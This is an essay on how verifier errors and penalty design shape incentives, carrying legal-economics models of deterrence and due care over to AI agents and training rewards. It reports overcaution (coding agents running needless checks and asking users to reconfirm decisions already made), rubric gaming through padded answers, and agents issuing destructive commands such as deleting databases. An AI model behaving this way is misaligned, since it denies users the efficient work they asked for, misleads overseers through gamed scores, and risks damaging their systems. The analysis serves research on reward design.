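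The asymmetry may not be general. Rizzolli and Tremewan report the opposite result from Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, who found that wrongful punishment did less damage than missed violations in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool.

### Penalties for someone else's violation

*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004 working paper, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2006) argues that the standard model covers only one way of convicting an innocent person. A speed camera can misread a car's speed, which is a *mistake of act*, or misread the number plate and fine another driver, which is a *mistake of identity*. Drivers may receive someone else's fine whether or not they speed, but by slowing down they still avoid a fine for their own speeding.

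Let γ be the probability of a penalty for someone else's violation. If the verifier makes no mistakes of act against compliant agents, the average penalty is (1 − β)f + γf for breaking the rule and γf for complying. The γf cancels, so the agent complies if f(1 − β) > g. On this view, mistakes of identity are unfair but have no direct effect on deterrence.

Lando considers several indirect effects and judges most of them small. For example, police may stop looking for the real offender once a court has convicted someone else. Even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led to the real offender, eliminating these wrongful convictions would raise an offender's chance of punishment by only three percentage points.

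Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that each mistake of identity also lets a guilty person go. In their example, offenders face a 50% chance of a $50 fine, so the law deters anyone who would gain less than $25. A 10% chance of being wrongly fined through a mistake of act lowers that threshold to $20. If the mistakes are of identity instead, the threshold returns to $25 under Lando's argument. But Garoupa and Rizzolli argue that offenders must then also be more likely to escape punishment for their own crimes. If that chance rises from 50% to 60%, the threshold is $20 again.

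They also note in a footnote that Lando's cancellation holds only if a person can be punished both for their own crime and for someone else's. If the court punishes someone for another person's crime only when it hasn't already punished them for their own, mistakes of identity fall more heavily on the innocent, and deterrence weakens even if β doesn't change.

These assumptions give quite different answers for g = 10, β = 0.3 and a 0.2 chance of a wrongful penalty:

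| What the wrongful penalty is for | Extra chance of a penalty from breaking the rule | f must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own act (Png) | 0.50 | 20 |
| Another's act, on top of any penalty for its own (Lando) | 0.70 | 14.3 |
| Another's act, with at most one penalty per agent | 0.56 | 17.9 |
| Another's act, with β rising by the same 0.2 (Garoupa and Rizzolli) | 0.50 | 20 |

The disagreement is largely about whether a wrongful conviction replaces a correct one. If the police would otherwise have caught the real offender, convicting someone else raises β, and Garoupa and Rizzolli are right. If the offender would have escaped anyway, β does not change. Garoupa and Rizzolli build the replacement into their model by setting the number of wrongful convictions equal to the number of wrongful acquittals. This seems too strong, since many crimes end with nobody convicted. Lando and Mungan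 (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, argue that mistakes of identity do not in themselves lower deterrence. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, says the literature has no consensus.

Another objection from Nicita and Rizzolli works against a broader claim than the one in Lando's paper. They argue that if wrongful convictions had no effect on deterrence, convicting everybody would minimise crime, because no guilty person would escape. But convicting people whatever they do involves many mistakes of act, and Lando accepts that such mistakes weaken deterrence when the choice is to comply or not.

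Most of the verifier errors measured so far are mistakes of act. A checker that rejects "½." or a test that requires a particular code structure misjudges the agent's own output, so Png's model applies. Mistakes of identity can arise when several agents share a code repository and a monitor blames the wrong one for deleting a file. If the monitor then stops investigating, the agent that deleted the file escapes the penalty because of the error, as Garoupa and Rizzolli describe. If the logs would never have identified that agent anyway, Lando's analysis fits better.

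Lando and Mungan also qualify the standard result for mistakes of act. A court can convict only people who are brought before it, and where a case requires actual harm, people who obey the law rarely are. A monitor that reviews a run only after something has broken is similar. Suppose it misjudges 30% of the compliant runs it reviews and 30% of the violations. If it reviews every run, f has to exceed 25. If it reviews every violation but only a tenth of compliant runs, a compliant agent's chance of a penalty is 0.03, and f has to exceed only 14.9. The formula still holds as long as α is a share of all compliant runs. Measuring α only on the reviewed ones overstates how much the errors weaken the penalty.

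### What carries over to AI agents

The condition f > g/J applies to any agent, human or not, that knows the penalty and the error rates and picks the option with the better average outcome. In practice the agent acts on the rates it believes, which may be wrong. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Ehrlich's 1982 point that people who see an innocent person convicted may assume the conviction was correct and conclude that offenders seldom escape. Wrongful penalties could then strengthen deterrence for a while, and an agent that can read other agents' penalty records might draw the same mistaken conclusion.

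The students in Milan were already risk-averse, but an AI agent may not be. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is average reward, which treats an even chance of 0 or 1 point the same as a certain half-point. An agent in training often has no counterpart to w either, since it doesn't normally carry savings from one task to the next. Training on average reward therefore gives developers no reason to assume that wrongful penalties do more damage than missed faults.

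A language model could still have picked up a dislike of risk from human writing, or from training that rewarded caution. A tester could check this with a version of Rizzolli and Stanca's second study, giving a model a balance of 0, 10 or 20, announcing a fine and the error rates, and counting how often it breaks the rule in each of the four conditions. A risk-neutral model should break it equally often in all four, because the average gain is always 5. If the rate changes with the starting balance, as it did for the students, the model is behaving as if it were risk-averse. If the rate changes with the type of error after the tester has matched the utility gains, something like loss aversion is affecting its choices.

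A larger penalty also can't always make up for a poor verifier, because it can change α and β, which the formula treats as fixed. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how this can happen when witnesses fear retaliation. In its model, a court convicts a defendant who has probably committed at least one of several possible offences. If the punishment is severe, the court convicts only when every witness makes an accusation, so a potential offender commits at most one offence. A witness who sees that offence then expects the others to have seen nothing, and has less reason to speak up. The reports become uninformative and offences become frequent, so a milder punishment can deter more.

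A test suite returns the same verdict whatever the penalty, so it doesn't have this problem. A verifier that relies on reports from other agents could, because those agents might not report a violation if a failed accusation would harm them. A larger penalty also gives an agent more reason to hide its own violation, and β rises if it succeeds.

Finally, the calculation assumes only two options. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, contrasts it with models in which people choose how much care to take. In those models, the same errors often lead people to take too much care.

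## How uncertain standards lead to too much or too little care

A coding agent that has finished a patch can submit it, run one test, run the whole suite, or run the suite three times and add checks nobody asked for. An AI judge may mark down runs for "insufficient" checking without a fixed standard for how much is enough. The agent may be penalized whatever it does, but a little more checking makes a penalty a little less likely. The condition f > g/J doesn't cover this case because it assumes the agent can only comply or not comply, and so can't do more than comply.

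People subject to legal standards such as "reasonable care" are in the same position, because they have to act before a court decides what was reasonable. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can make people too careful or too careless, even if they are risk-neutral and the court is right on average. The journal version is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

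### Two opposing incentives

Let x be the agent's carelessness, for example the amount of checking it skips. Carelessness saves the agent effort, a benefit B(x), and causes others an expected harm L(x). The best level, x*, maximises B(x) − L(x). At that level the slopes of the two curves are equal, B′(x*) = L′(x*), so slightly more carelessness would harm others as much as it would benefit the agent.

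The verifier penalises the agent if x is above some standard, and the penalty equals the full harm L(x). The agent doesn't know the standard when it acts, only how likely the various possibilities are. F(x) is the probability that the standard lies below x, which makes it the chance of a penalty at that level of carelessness. On average the agent ends up with

$$B(x) - F(x)L(x)$$

and a slight increase in x changes this at the rate

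$$B'(x) - F(x)L'(x) - F'(x)L(x)$$

At x* we can replace B′ with L′, which gives

$$[1 - F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

If this is positive, the agent gains by taking slightly less care than is best, and if it is negative, by taking more.

The positive part, [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*), comes from the chance of escaping a penalty. Skipping one more check adds to the expected harm, but it raises the agent's penalty only when the verifier imposes one. The agent therefore discounts the added harm by its chance of escaping, which encourages it to take too little care.

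The negative part, F′(x\*)L(x\*), comes from the agent's ability to change its chance of a penalty. F′ measures how fast that chance falls as the agent takes more care, and L is the penalty it avoids each time it escapes. This encourages excess care, because extra caution protects the agent from the whole penalty, not just from the small amount of harm it prevents.

### A worked example

Suppose B(x) = 2x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2. Then B′(x) = 2 − x and L′(x) = x, so the best level is x* = 1, where the harm is 0.5. Without penalties the agent would choose x = 2. The standard follows a normal distribution centred on 1 with spread (standard deviation) s. The verifier is therefore as likely to be too strict as too lenient, and F(1) = 0.5. The height of a normal curve at its centre is 0.3989/s, which is F′(1). Putting these into the expression gives

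$$0.5 \times 1 - \frac{0.3989}{s} \times 0.5 = 0.5 - \frac{0.1995}{s}$$

With s = 0.2 this is about −0.5, so the agent takes too much care. With s = 0.8 it is about +0.25, so the agent takes too little care. The change from too much care to too little happens near s = 0.4.

The expression gives only the direction of the distortion. When solved, it shows that the agent does best at x = 0.92 when s = 0.2 and at x = 1.10 when s = 0.8. The distortion doesn't grow steadily with s. Excess care peaks at about x = 0.90 when s is a little above 0.1, then shrinks as the standard becomes clearer still, because a small margin of safety then avoids nearly all penalties.

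Errors that are equally likely in both directions don't cancel out, as Calfee and Craswell argue against earlier writers who thought that only biased errors would change behaviour. In their accident example, the agent takes too little care only if the best level of risk is close to zero, where the expected harm is so small that the agent has little to gain by avoiding liability for it. Schwartz concludes that uncertainty will generally lead to too much care unless judges and juries disagree a great deal about what is reasonable. According to Calfee and Craswell, risk aversion further increases care, since a risk-averse person will pay more to reduce the chance of liability.

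### Penalties that jump and penalties that rise from zero

The incentive to take excess care depends on a jump in the penalty. If the standard turns out to be 1, an agent at x = 1 pays nothing, and an agent barely above 1 pays slightly more than 0.5. Suppose the agent instead pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allows, L(x) − L(z), where z is the standard. This *incremental* penalty starts at zero and rises. A slight increase in x now changes the agent's average outcome at the rate B′(x) − F(x)L′(x), which at x* equals

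$$[1 - F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*)$$

The term with F′ disappears because an agent that barely exceeds the standard receives almost no penalty, and so gains almost nothing by staying below it. The remaining term can't be negative, so uncertainty leads only to laxity. In the example, the agent chooses 1.14 when s = 0.2 and 1.24 when s = 0.8.

Schwartz cites Kahan's example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly requires eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence is liable for every injury, building the extra foot removes all liability. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more than it saves, and the owner builds the ten-foot fence despite the courts' error.

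Courts can easily tell whether a ball would have cleared a higher fence, but have more trouble telling whether a speeding driver would have hit the same pedestrian at a lawful speed. Schwartz suggests that in cases like the driver's, courts may ignore the question and impose liability for all the harm, so liability jumps once the driver exceeds the speed limit. A test suite that awards 1 or 0 creates a similar jump, because a patch that narrowly fails gets the same 0 as a useless one.

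### Why dividing by the chance of punishment fails

Under a traditional rule in law and economics, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If only a quarter of violations lead to punishment, the penalty should be four times the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, explains that the rule fails when better behaviour also makes punishment less likely, unless the multiplier changes with each defendant's behaviour.

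In Craswell's example, a firm has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A precaution would reduce the damage to $5 million, which saves society $10,000 on average. Without the precaution, a firm that has a leak faces a 25% chance of liability. The value of the precaution to the firm depends on how far it lowers that chance:

| Chance of liability with the precaution | Firm's saving if it pays only for the damage | Constant multiplier that makes the saving $10,000 |
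|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

The traditional multiplier of 4 is right only in the top row. If the precaution lowers the chance of liability to 10%, it saves the firm $40,000 under a multiplier of 4, so the firm would spend up to that much on a precaution worth $10,000. Using a multiplier of 4 for careless firms and 10 for careful ones would fix this, but the careful firm would then pay $50 million for a leak and the careless one $24 million, which few people would consider fair.

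Many penalties are a fixed amount, whatever the harm. The point that a failed patch loses is one of these. For a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell derive

$$K^* = \frac{L'(x^*)}{F'(x^*)}$$

This formula divides the extra harm from slightly less care by the extra chance of punishment, while the traditional rule divides the total harm by the total chance. In the worked example, the formula gives a fine of 0.5 when the standard is fairly clear (s = 0.2) and 2.0 when it is vague (s = 0.8). The traditional rule gives 0.5/0.5 = 1.0 in both cases, which is twice the formula's fine in the first case and half of it in the second.

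The table shows what the agent in the worked example would choose under several penalties. The best level is 1, and lower numbers mean more care.

| Penalty when the verifier judges x too high | Choice with s = 0.2 | Choice with s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full harm | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Full harm × 2 (traditional rule) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Harm beyond the standard | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Harm beyond the standard × 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
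| Fixed fine of 1.0 (traditional rule) | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Fixed fine of L′/F′ (0.5 or 2.0) | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The traditional multiplier works for the incremental penalty, as Calfee and Craswell also show in general. It causes excess care at both levels of uncertainty when applied to the full harm. The right multipliers for the full harm would be 0.67 for s = 0.2 and 1.33 for s = 0.8.

The 2.00 in the last row shows a weakness in the formula for the fixed fine. The formula ensures that the agent can't gain by moving slightly away from x = 1, but with s = 0.2 it can gain by moving a long way. At x = 1 it has an even chance of being fined and gets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 on average. At x = 2 it is almost certain to be fined, but it gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. No fixed fine produces x = 1 here. If the fine is below about 0.85, the agent ignores the standard and accepts the fine. If the fine is higher, the agent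 takes excess care.

A designer can also change the standard. Calfee and Craswell show that relaxing it usually makes the agent less careful, though by less than the change in the standard. With s = 0.2 and a penalty equal to the full harm, centring the standard on about 1.15 instead of 1 would bring the agent to x = 1. To make this adjustment, the designer must know roughly how uncertain the agent is, which is hard to measure in people but perhaps easier in a model the designer can run thousands of times.

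### Extra checks and needless confirmations

Coding agents do take a great deal of unnecessary care, especially when nobody has told them how much is enough. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 pairs of coding tasks. One version of each task contains a fact that makes some precaution unnecessary, such as how many test runs the user wants. The other version omits or reverses the fact. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2–58.7% of runs even when the fact was there. The averages varied with the kind of fact:

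| What the task establishes | Took the precaution without this fact | Took it with this fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone else handles the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much checking the user wants | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Removing a stated limit on checking increased the extra work in all eight models, by up to 68.7 percentage points. This fits the idea that agents take more care when they can't tell how much is expected. But an unclear standard can't be the whole explanation, because it made almost no difference when agents had evidence that someone else would handle the risk, such as an automated system that runs the tests.

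The agents' unnecessary precautions included asking users to reconfirm decisions already made. Twenty developers rated completed runs without knowing which ones contained unnecessary precautions. They would have accepted 38% of the runs with such precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others. Some extra care therefore makes an agent's work less acceptable to users as well as more expensive to compute.

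Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), a second team with several of the same members, compared tasks that stated the required amount of checking with tasks that left the agent to infer it. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* reports that four frontier models checked too much in 2.6–21.4% of runs when the instructions stated the amount, and in 64.0–97.9% when they didn't. Runs with excess checking took about 1.5 times as long as runs of the same task with proportionate checking.

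Neither experiment shows that penalties caused the excess. In the second, runs with excess checks passed the final test almost exactly as often as runs without them, so a reward for passing would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the extra checks. Calfee and Craswell's incentive exists only when F′ is above zero, and in these cases F′ was roughly zero. Luo, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to verify their own work where it helped and then done so too often.

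Training could still produce that habit through the mechanism in the model. If thorough attempts pass more often than hasty ones, reinforcement learning makes thoroughness more likely, even if the agent knows nothing about F. A reward based only on passing also doesn't penalize effort, so the agent gains from more care wherever F′ is positive. Where F′ falls to zero, it stops gaining but has no reason to cut back. This explanation of the excess care is plausible, and an experiment could test it by training some copies of an AI model against a clear standard and others against an unclear one.

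Excess checking is hard to correct simply by penalising it. Luo, Liu and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and rewarded only successful runs that contained no excess checks and skipped no required ones. After 12 rounds, the share of runs with excess or missing checks was no lower, mainly because every run received the same reward in 71% of the groups on tasks without a stated amount. Training the model instead on pairs of alternative next steps, taken from the point where a run first went too far, lowered the share from 70.3% to 58.9% and the median run time from 143 to 90 seconds. After an earlier round that used only examples discouraging excess, the model skipped the required check in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks.

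### Padding and hedged answers

Padding an answer is like running an extra check. A model in training has no access to the rubric that an AI judge will use, so adding a sentence might satisfy a criterion and will seldom violate one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results of training a model this way on medical questions. The model's answers became four times as long, and its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

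The same paper measured the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an additional item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate, so length itself wasn't the main problem. The model had learned to collect easy points instead of making the important decision, so its behaviour was partly gaming and only partly excess care.

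In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) similarly found that training improved scores mainly on criteria that check whether an answer is complete or whether something is present. These criteria were associated with longer answers that made more claims, though the evidence for this link is correlational. Judges working without a rubric preferred the model as it was before this training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models that add filler to satisfy "completeness" criteria.

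Rubrics don't always have this effect. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for following instructions shortened the average answer by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Presumably superfluous text is more likely to violate an instruction about style or format than an item on a medical checklist, so adding it is riskier.

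Hedged answers could arise in the same way, though this example is an illustration, not a finding. Suppose a judge penalizes answers that seem overconfident, and the agent can't tell how much confidence is too much. Each "may" or "in some cases" makes a penalty a little less likely, so the agent keeps adding them even when they no longer inform the reader. If the judge's verdicts on confidence were close to random, a qualification would hardly change the chance of a penalty, and the agent would have little reason to add one.

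### When an unclear standard helps

*Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that uncertainty can be useful when care costs some people more than others but the law holds everyone to one standard. If people know the standard exactly, most of them do precisely what it requires (more than 95% in one version of the model). People who could easily do more don't, and many people for whom care is expensive do more than is worthwhile.

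Under an uncertain standard, the chance of liability falls gradually as a person takes more care, rather than dropping sharply at a fixed line. Each person then weighs the effort of a little more care against the reduction in risk, so people who find care easy take more of it. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this smoothing. They also describe projection, in which people who don't know the standard infer it partly from their own circumstances. Someone who finds care easy assumes that others do too and expects a stricter standard, which is roughly the one that would ideally apply to that person.

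The benefit depends on the amount of uncertainty. In their numerical example, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents and precautions, because people take too much care. More uncertainty brings the total down almost to the lowest possible level. A great deal of uncertainty raises it above the level under a perfectly clear standard, because nearly everyone takes too little care.

How much checking a coding agent should do depends on the task. A rule to run the full test suite once is wasteful for a corrected typo and may be inadequate for a change to a payment system, so a vaguer instruction could in principle let the agent match its checking to the task. The frontier models that Luo, Liu and colleagues tested didn't do this well, as each ran the full suite unnecessarily in about half of its runs when the instructions left the amount of checking open. For agents like these,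 it seems better to state the amount when the designer knows it.

Unclear standards may also make a verifier harder to game. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci cite 2018 work by Ederer and colleagues in which an agent has less opportunity to game a scheme if it doesn't know how much weight each performance measure carries. Uncertainty can also harm or benefit the agent itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes a model by Baker and Raskolnikov in which uncertainty harms firms if larger deviations from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. According to Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, the same work finds that uncertainty can benefit someone who asks a regulator for approval in advance, if the regulator is more likely to approve proposals that clear the standard by a wide margin. An agent that asks a monitor for permission before running a risky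 command is in a similar position.

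## When agents abstain or stop acting

Extra checks and hedged wording make a penalty less likely, but declining the task can remove the risk altogether. The models of compliance and care leave this option out because in them the agent always does the task.

### How wrongful penalties discourage useful activity

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, ask why society benefits when courts make fewer errors about who is liable. One benefit concerns how much of an activity people do rather than how carefully they do it. A driver decides how many miles to drive as well as how to change lanes. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that wrongful liability weakens deterrence and also discourages people from taking part in desirable activities. The discouragement affects people who would never break the rule, because they are the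 ones who pay wrongful penalties.

Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* gives the examples of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of mistaken malpractice suits and firms that hold back legitimate price promotions. In Kaplow's model, some people can do something useful, others can do something harmful, and anyone can do nothing instead. Suppose the court reviews every act and imposes a penalty f, wrongly penalising useful acts with probability α and missing harmful ones with probability β. A useful act is then worth doing only if its benefit exceeds αf, and a harmful act only if its gain exceeds (1 − β)f. Because doing nothing carries no penalty, a higher α in this model discourages useful acts without changing how well harmful ones are deterred.

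Suppose f = 20 and a designer can make a monitor lenient or strict:

| Setting | α | β | J | Deters harmful acts with a gain below | Discourages useful acts worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.4 |
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 17 | 2.0 |

If agents can only comply or not comply, the strict setting is better because it has the higher J. Once they can also do nothing, Kaplow shows that the best setting depends on factors J leaves out: how much harm the bad acts do, how common useful opportunities are, how many people are close to giving up those opportunities, and what is lost when they do. If most of an agent's opportunities are harmless jobs worth between 0.4 and 2 to it, the lenient setting is probably better.

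Kaplow also notes that demanding stronger evidence can increase wrongful penalties, because people return to useful activities and come under review again. A low count of wrongful penalties is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is accurate, since agents may have stopped doing the work it used to misjudge.

Less activity can be a good thing. Polinsky and Shavell explain that people who escape liability by taking proper care tend to do too much of a risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm they still cause, such as the accidents that careful drivers have. Occasional wrongful penalties could in principle bring the amount of driving closer to the best level, but only by luck, since their average cost depends on the court's error rate and not on the remaining harm.

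People in Kaplow's model know whether their act is harmful, but firms in a model by Polo and a co-author (2008) must invest in an innovation before they know whether using it will be legal. In the second model, wrongful penalties discourage innovative effort and missed faults encourage it. An agent facing a hard question is in much the same position as these firms, because it doesn't know whether its answer is right.

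### A rule for when to answer

The rule in this part is an original calculation, not a published result. An accepted answer earns 1, a penalised answer costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. The agent's answer is right with probability p. The verifier accepts right answers at rate 1 − α and wrong ones at rate β, so the chance that it accepts this answer is

$$a = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta = \beta + p(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

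Answering earns a − λ(1 − a) on average, which is better than nothing if a is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Provided that J is positive, the agent should therefore answer only if

$$p > \frac{\dfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} - \beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

The table gives this bar for three penalty sizes. "Never" means the bar is 1 or higher, so even an agent certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it.

| α | β | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
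|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | never |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 | never | never |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.79 | never |

Wrongful penalties make the agent abstain more often, and missed faults make it guess more. Suppose the penalty is λ = 3 and the agent meets questions at every level of confidence equally often. With a perfect verifier, it answers 25% of them. If the verifier wrongly penalises 10% of correct answers (α = 0.1), the agent answers only 17%, and about 79% of the additional answers it withholds would have been right. If the verifier instead misses 20% of wrong answers (β = 0.2) and makes no wrongful penalties, the agent answers 31%, and about 28% of the extra answers are wrong.

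The two errors have equal weight in Png's result for an agent that must choose between complying and not, but they don't here. Starting from a perfect verifier, α counts λ times as much as β. With λ = 3, one percentage point of α raises the bar for acting by 0.75 points, and one percentage point of β lowers it by 0.25. This is because an agent at the bar is right three times out of four, so it risks a wrongful penalty three times as often as it could benefit from a missed fault.

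The agent stops answering altogether once α reaches 1/(1 + λ), whatever β is. This limit is 0.25 when λ = 3 and 0.10 when λ = 9. A designer who uses heavy penalties to stop an agent from guessing therefore needs a verifier that rarely rejects good answers. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had an α of 0.05–0.22 on maths, which is below the limit for λ = 3, and 0.42–0.65 on general science, which is far above it.

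At the opposite extreme, if β is above λ/(1 + λ), even answers that are certain to be wrong earn a positive reward on average. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of a stronger model's wrong solutions. With λ = 3, a wrong solution would earn 0.83 − 3 × 0.17 = 0.32 on average from that judge.

The analysis so far assumes that the checker's errors are random. Suppose instead that it rejects every answer written as an interval and judges all other answers correctly. If a tenth of correct answers are intervals, the average α is still 0.1, but an agent that can recognise questions with interval answers will abstain on all of them and keep its threshold for answering the rest at 0.75.

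### Training models to say "I don't know"

Ordinary tests and training rewards usually have λ = 0, since a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. The bar for answering is then zero or lower, so the agent should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading helps explain why models keep inventing facts. When asked for one co-author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, a leading open model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper also compares an imaginary model that always admits uncertainty with an otherwise similar one that guesses when unsure, and finds that the second would score higher on most benchmarks.

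Under GRPO, giving points only for correct answers discourages abstention. Suppose a model writes eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The mean score is 0.25, and "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. If wrong answers also lose a point, the mean falls to −0.375 and "I don't know" gets an advantage of +0.44.

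If the verifier then mistakenly rejects one of the two correct answers, the advantage of "I don't know" rises to +0.90, while the rejected answer gets −0.54. Training on these advantages pushes the model towards abstaining, even if it has no estimate of p, α or β.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertain answers, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing. They propose that each test state how confident a model should be before it answers, and deduct points for errors. With a perfect verifier, a confidence target of 75% corresponds to an error penalty of λ = 3.

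Several teams have trained models on similar rewards. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a common one, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It finds that answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being correct exceeds 0.5, which is the λ = 1 case without verifier errors. It then replaces the fixed zero with a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. A noisy verifier would distort this success rate. If it rejects a fifth of correct answers, a true success rate of 60% appears as 48%, which is low enough to make abstaining look better.

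*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at −1 and varies the reward for saying "I don't know". With that reward at 0.5, a model would need to be more than 75% confident for answering to be the better choice, the same threshold as when λ = 3 and abstaining earns nothing. The paper found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

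*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles, maths and medical questions with different error penalties λ, and the models learned to take different amounts of risk. However, the frontier models of the time hardly reacted when the penalty was only announced in a prompt. The theory of announced penalties may therefore have described those models poorly, although newer ones could respond more. The training used exact verification, so it doesn't test how the verifier's error rate α changes the confidence an agent needs before it answers.

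Less exact checkers are likely to impose some wrongful penalties. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) mentions valid answers that fail because the checker's list omits them. A model that often loses points this way has an incentive to stop answering questions it can answer.

Training can also make a model abstain more than intended. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) offers a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues. According to the paper, when a model can choose to abstain, the reward can lose its influence on training, and so can the "KL anchor", a term in the training objective that holds the model close to its starting point. The paper also derives the "abstention trap" that other teams had reported as a practical obstacle. If all the responses in a group are "I don't know", their rewards are equal, and the model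 gets no new evidence that answering would earn more reward. The paper's solution is to score both the correctness of the answer and the confidence the model reports with it, giving correctness more weight.

### Penalties from an exact verifier

The incentive to do nothing exists even when the verifier makes no errors. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with a rule engine that made no mistakes about its own rules, so their main experiments show the effect of penalties without noise.

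Li and Shi's motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls for someone. It might settle a billing dispute faster by calling repeatedly or skipping a bank's authentication steps, and a reward for settling the dispute can't discourage this. They therefore kept the outcome reward and added a rule engine that checks each action and the situation before it, penalising forbidden steps and giving credit for required ones. Training applies this signal to the text of that action, whereas standard GRPO spreads one score over the whole attempt. Li and Shi also normalised the two signals separately so that the outcome reward couldn't outweigh the penalties.

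On TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system, the rule engine penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the penalties and five times without:

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
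| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between runs. But the model rarely completed a task under either reward, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a loss of ability. The increase in productive actions is better evidence that the agent hadn't become passive. On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, where success rates were high, the full method also brought violations close to zero without lowering those rates.

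Penalties alone had the opposite effect. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They penalised steps that produced an error and gave no reward for finishing a proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. They call this the *inaction trap*. Under the abstention rule, an accepted answer here earns 0 instead of 1, so answering never scores higher than abstaining, however confident the agent is. When they added a credit for verified progress, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached full success.

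Li and Shi draw four design rules from these experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every "unproductive step" by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies. Without the credit, the agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
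4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action early in training, and choose a target that is hard to game. Li and Shi gave the agents a few scripted demonstrations for this purpose.

The need for demonstrations was clearest in a task where the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before it could write to a protected file. The model never read the access-control file on its own, even when the prompt contained the rule, so training with rewards alone had no compliant behaviour to reinforce and failed completely. One demonstration was enough to raise success on new versions of the task to 100%.

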